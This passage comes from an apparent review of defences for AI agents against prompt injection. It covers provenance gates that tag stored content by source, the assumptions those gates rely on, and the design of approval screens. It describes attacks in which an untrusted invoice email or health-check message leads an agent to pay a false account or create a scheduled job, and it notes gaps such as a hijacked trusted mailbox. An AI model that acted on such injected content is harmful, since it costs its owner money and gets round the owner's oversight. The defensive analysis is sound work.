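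A false fact may be harder for AttriGuard to catch than a command. He and colleagues include attacks that change a value in a permitted call, and their comparison is meant to detect such changes. But if the weakened version of an invoice keeps the false account number as useful information, the agent will probably propose the same payment from both versions, leaving AttriGuard no difference to detect. Nobody in these studies tested AttriGuard on the task-tampering cases, so this remains a prediction.

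### Provenance gates for stored content

Tracking origin within a single task doesn't help if a saved note loses its source label before the agent uses it in a later task. Maloyan and Namiot propose provenance gates to close this gap. Every email, file or message gets a source tag when it arrives. Anything the agent derives from these inputs, such as a memory note or a scheduled job, inherits the tags of everything that contributed to it.

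Before the agent sends a message, changes a file outside its temporary workspace, creates a scheduled job or does anything else with a lasting or external effect, software outside the model collects the tags of everything that influenced the action. Write P for that set of sources and T for the sources the owner trusts. The gate allows the action only if one of these conditions holds:

- P ⊆ T, meaning that every source is trusted.
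- The owner has approved that exact action.

In the example of the emailed health check, the saved note is still tagged as coming from the outsider, so the gate blocks the scheduled job even though the owner asked for one. The gate would also stop an invoice agent from relying on a saved note about a supplier's new account if the note came from an untrusted email.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate never allows an action that fails both conditions, provided that seven assumptions hold:

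1. Every read and write of relevant content passes through one of the system's checkpoints.
2. Source tags come from the authenticated channel, and the model can't edit them.
3. The system can list everything that influenced an action, and refuses the action if it can't.
4. Approvals arrive only through a separate, hardware-verified channel that the model can't write to.
5. Nobody can forge an approval.
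6. Each approval works only once.
7. The digital fingerprint that ties an approval to an action is unique in practice.

The proof follows fairly directly from these assumptions, so the difficult part is making them true in a working product. For example, a plug-in that writes to a file without passing a checkpoint would break the first assumption. Even if all seven hold, an email from a trusted supplier's hijacked mailbox would pass the gate without violating the theorem.

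The evidence so far is 42 software tests. Some check that the gate follows its rules, and others check that the relevant code exists in OpenClaw, the personal agent that Maloyan and Namiot studied. A small prototype, which uses stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw, covers five of the ten planned checkpoints and blocks the scheduled job in the health-check example. Nobody has deployed the full design or tested it against an attacker who adapts.

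The design could severely disrupt ordinary tasks. It treats everything the model has already seen in the session as an influence on each later action, and summaries keep the tags of the text they replace. Once an invoice agent had read one email from an untrusted sender, it would need approval for every later payment in that session, even those unrelated to the email. Starting a new session for each invoice would limit the problem, but every invoice from an untrusted supplier would still need approval.

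### Human approval and what the screen should show

Human approval protects a payment only if the person examines the request. OpenAI, Costa and colleagues, and Tallam and Miller all warn about needless confirmations, but these warnings don't include measured approval rates. A company could estimate its own rate by occasionally adding harmless test requests with wrong account numbers and counting how often staff approve them.

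Asking a clerk to approve fewer payments may catch more fraud. Suppose an agent prepares 200 payments a week, two of which have false account numbers. If the clerk must approve all 200 and properly examines one in five, the clerk will examine an average of 0.4 false payments a week. If software refers only the four payments with new account numbers, and the clerk properly examines nine in ten of those, the average rises to 1.8. This assumes that the software refers both false payments, so it needs a reliable record of where each account number came from.

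Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. An agent could list calendar events after a basic check, but would need a light confirmation to move a file if any value came from an untrusted source, and full checks and multi-factor approval to send a wire transfer. For a company that pays hundreds of invoices, asking about every transfer would recreate the original problem. The company could reserve the most careful approval for payments where the account is new or the amount differs from its records.

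An approval screen can also fail by not showing where a command's data came from. OpenClaw asks its owner to approve some commands, but Maloyan and Namiot found that this check depends on the visible command and not on the origin of its data. In the health-check example, the owner would not see that an outsider had supplied the reporting address. The prompt "Pay the packaging supplier $4,180?" also omits the origin of its data, so an employee who expects to pay that invoice has no reason to refuse.

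When an account number changes, the screen should show the new number next to the one in the supplier record. It should name the email or document that first supplied the new number, with the date and the domain that passed authentication. It should also show whether anyone has confirmed the change, who did so, and which phone number they used. If nobody has, the employee can see that the only evidence for the new number is an email and that someone needs to call the supplier.

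Ordinary software should fill in these details from the original records, because an agent misled by the criminal's email might write that the supplier had confirmed its new account.

Maloyan and Namiot want a separate device to show the complete action for approval, but they accept that people may overlook a harmful detail in a long display. An employee is more likely to notice a mismatch between two account numbers shown side by side than one wrong digit among thirty lines of technical data.

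The approval should cover only the payment the employee saw, as Blackburn and colleagues also propose. Before sending the money, the payment program should compare the final account number and amount with the approved ones and stop if either has changed.
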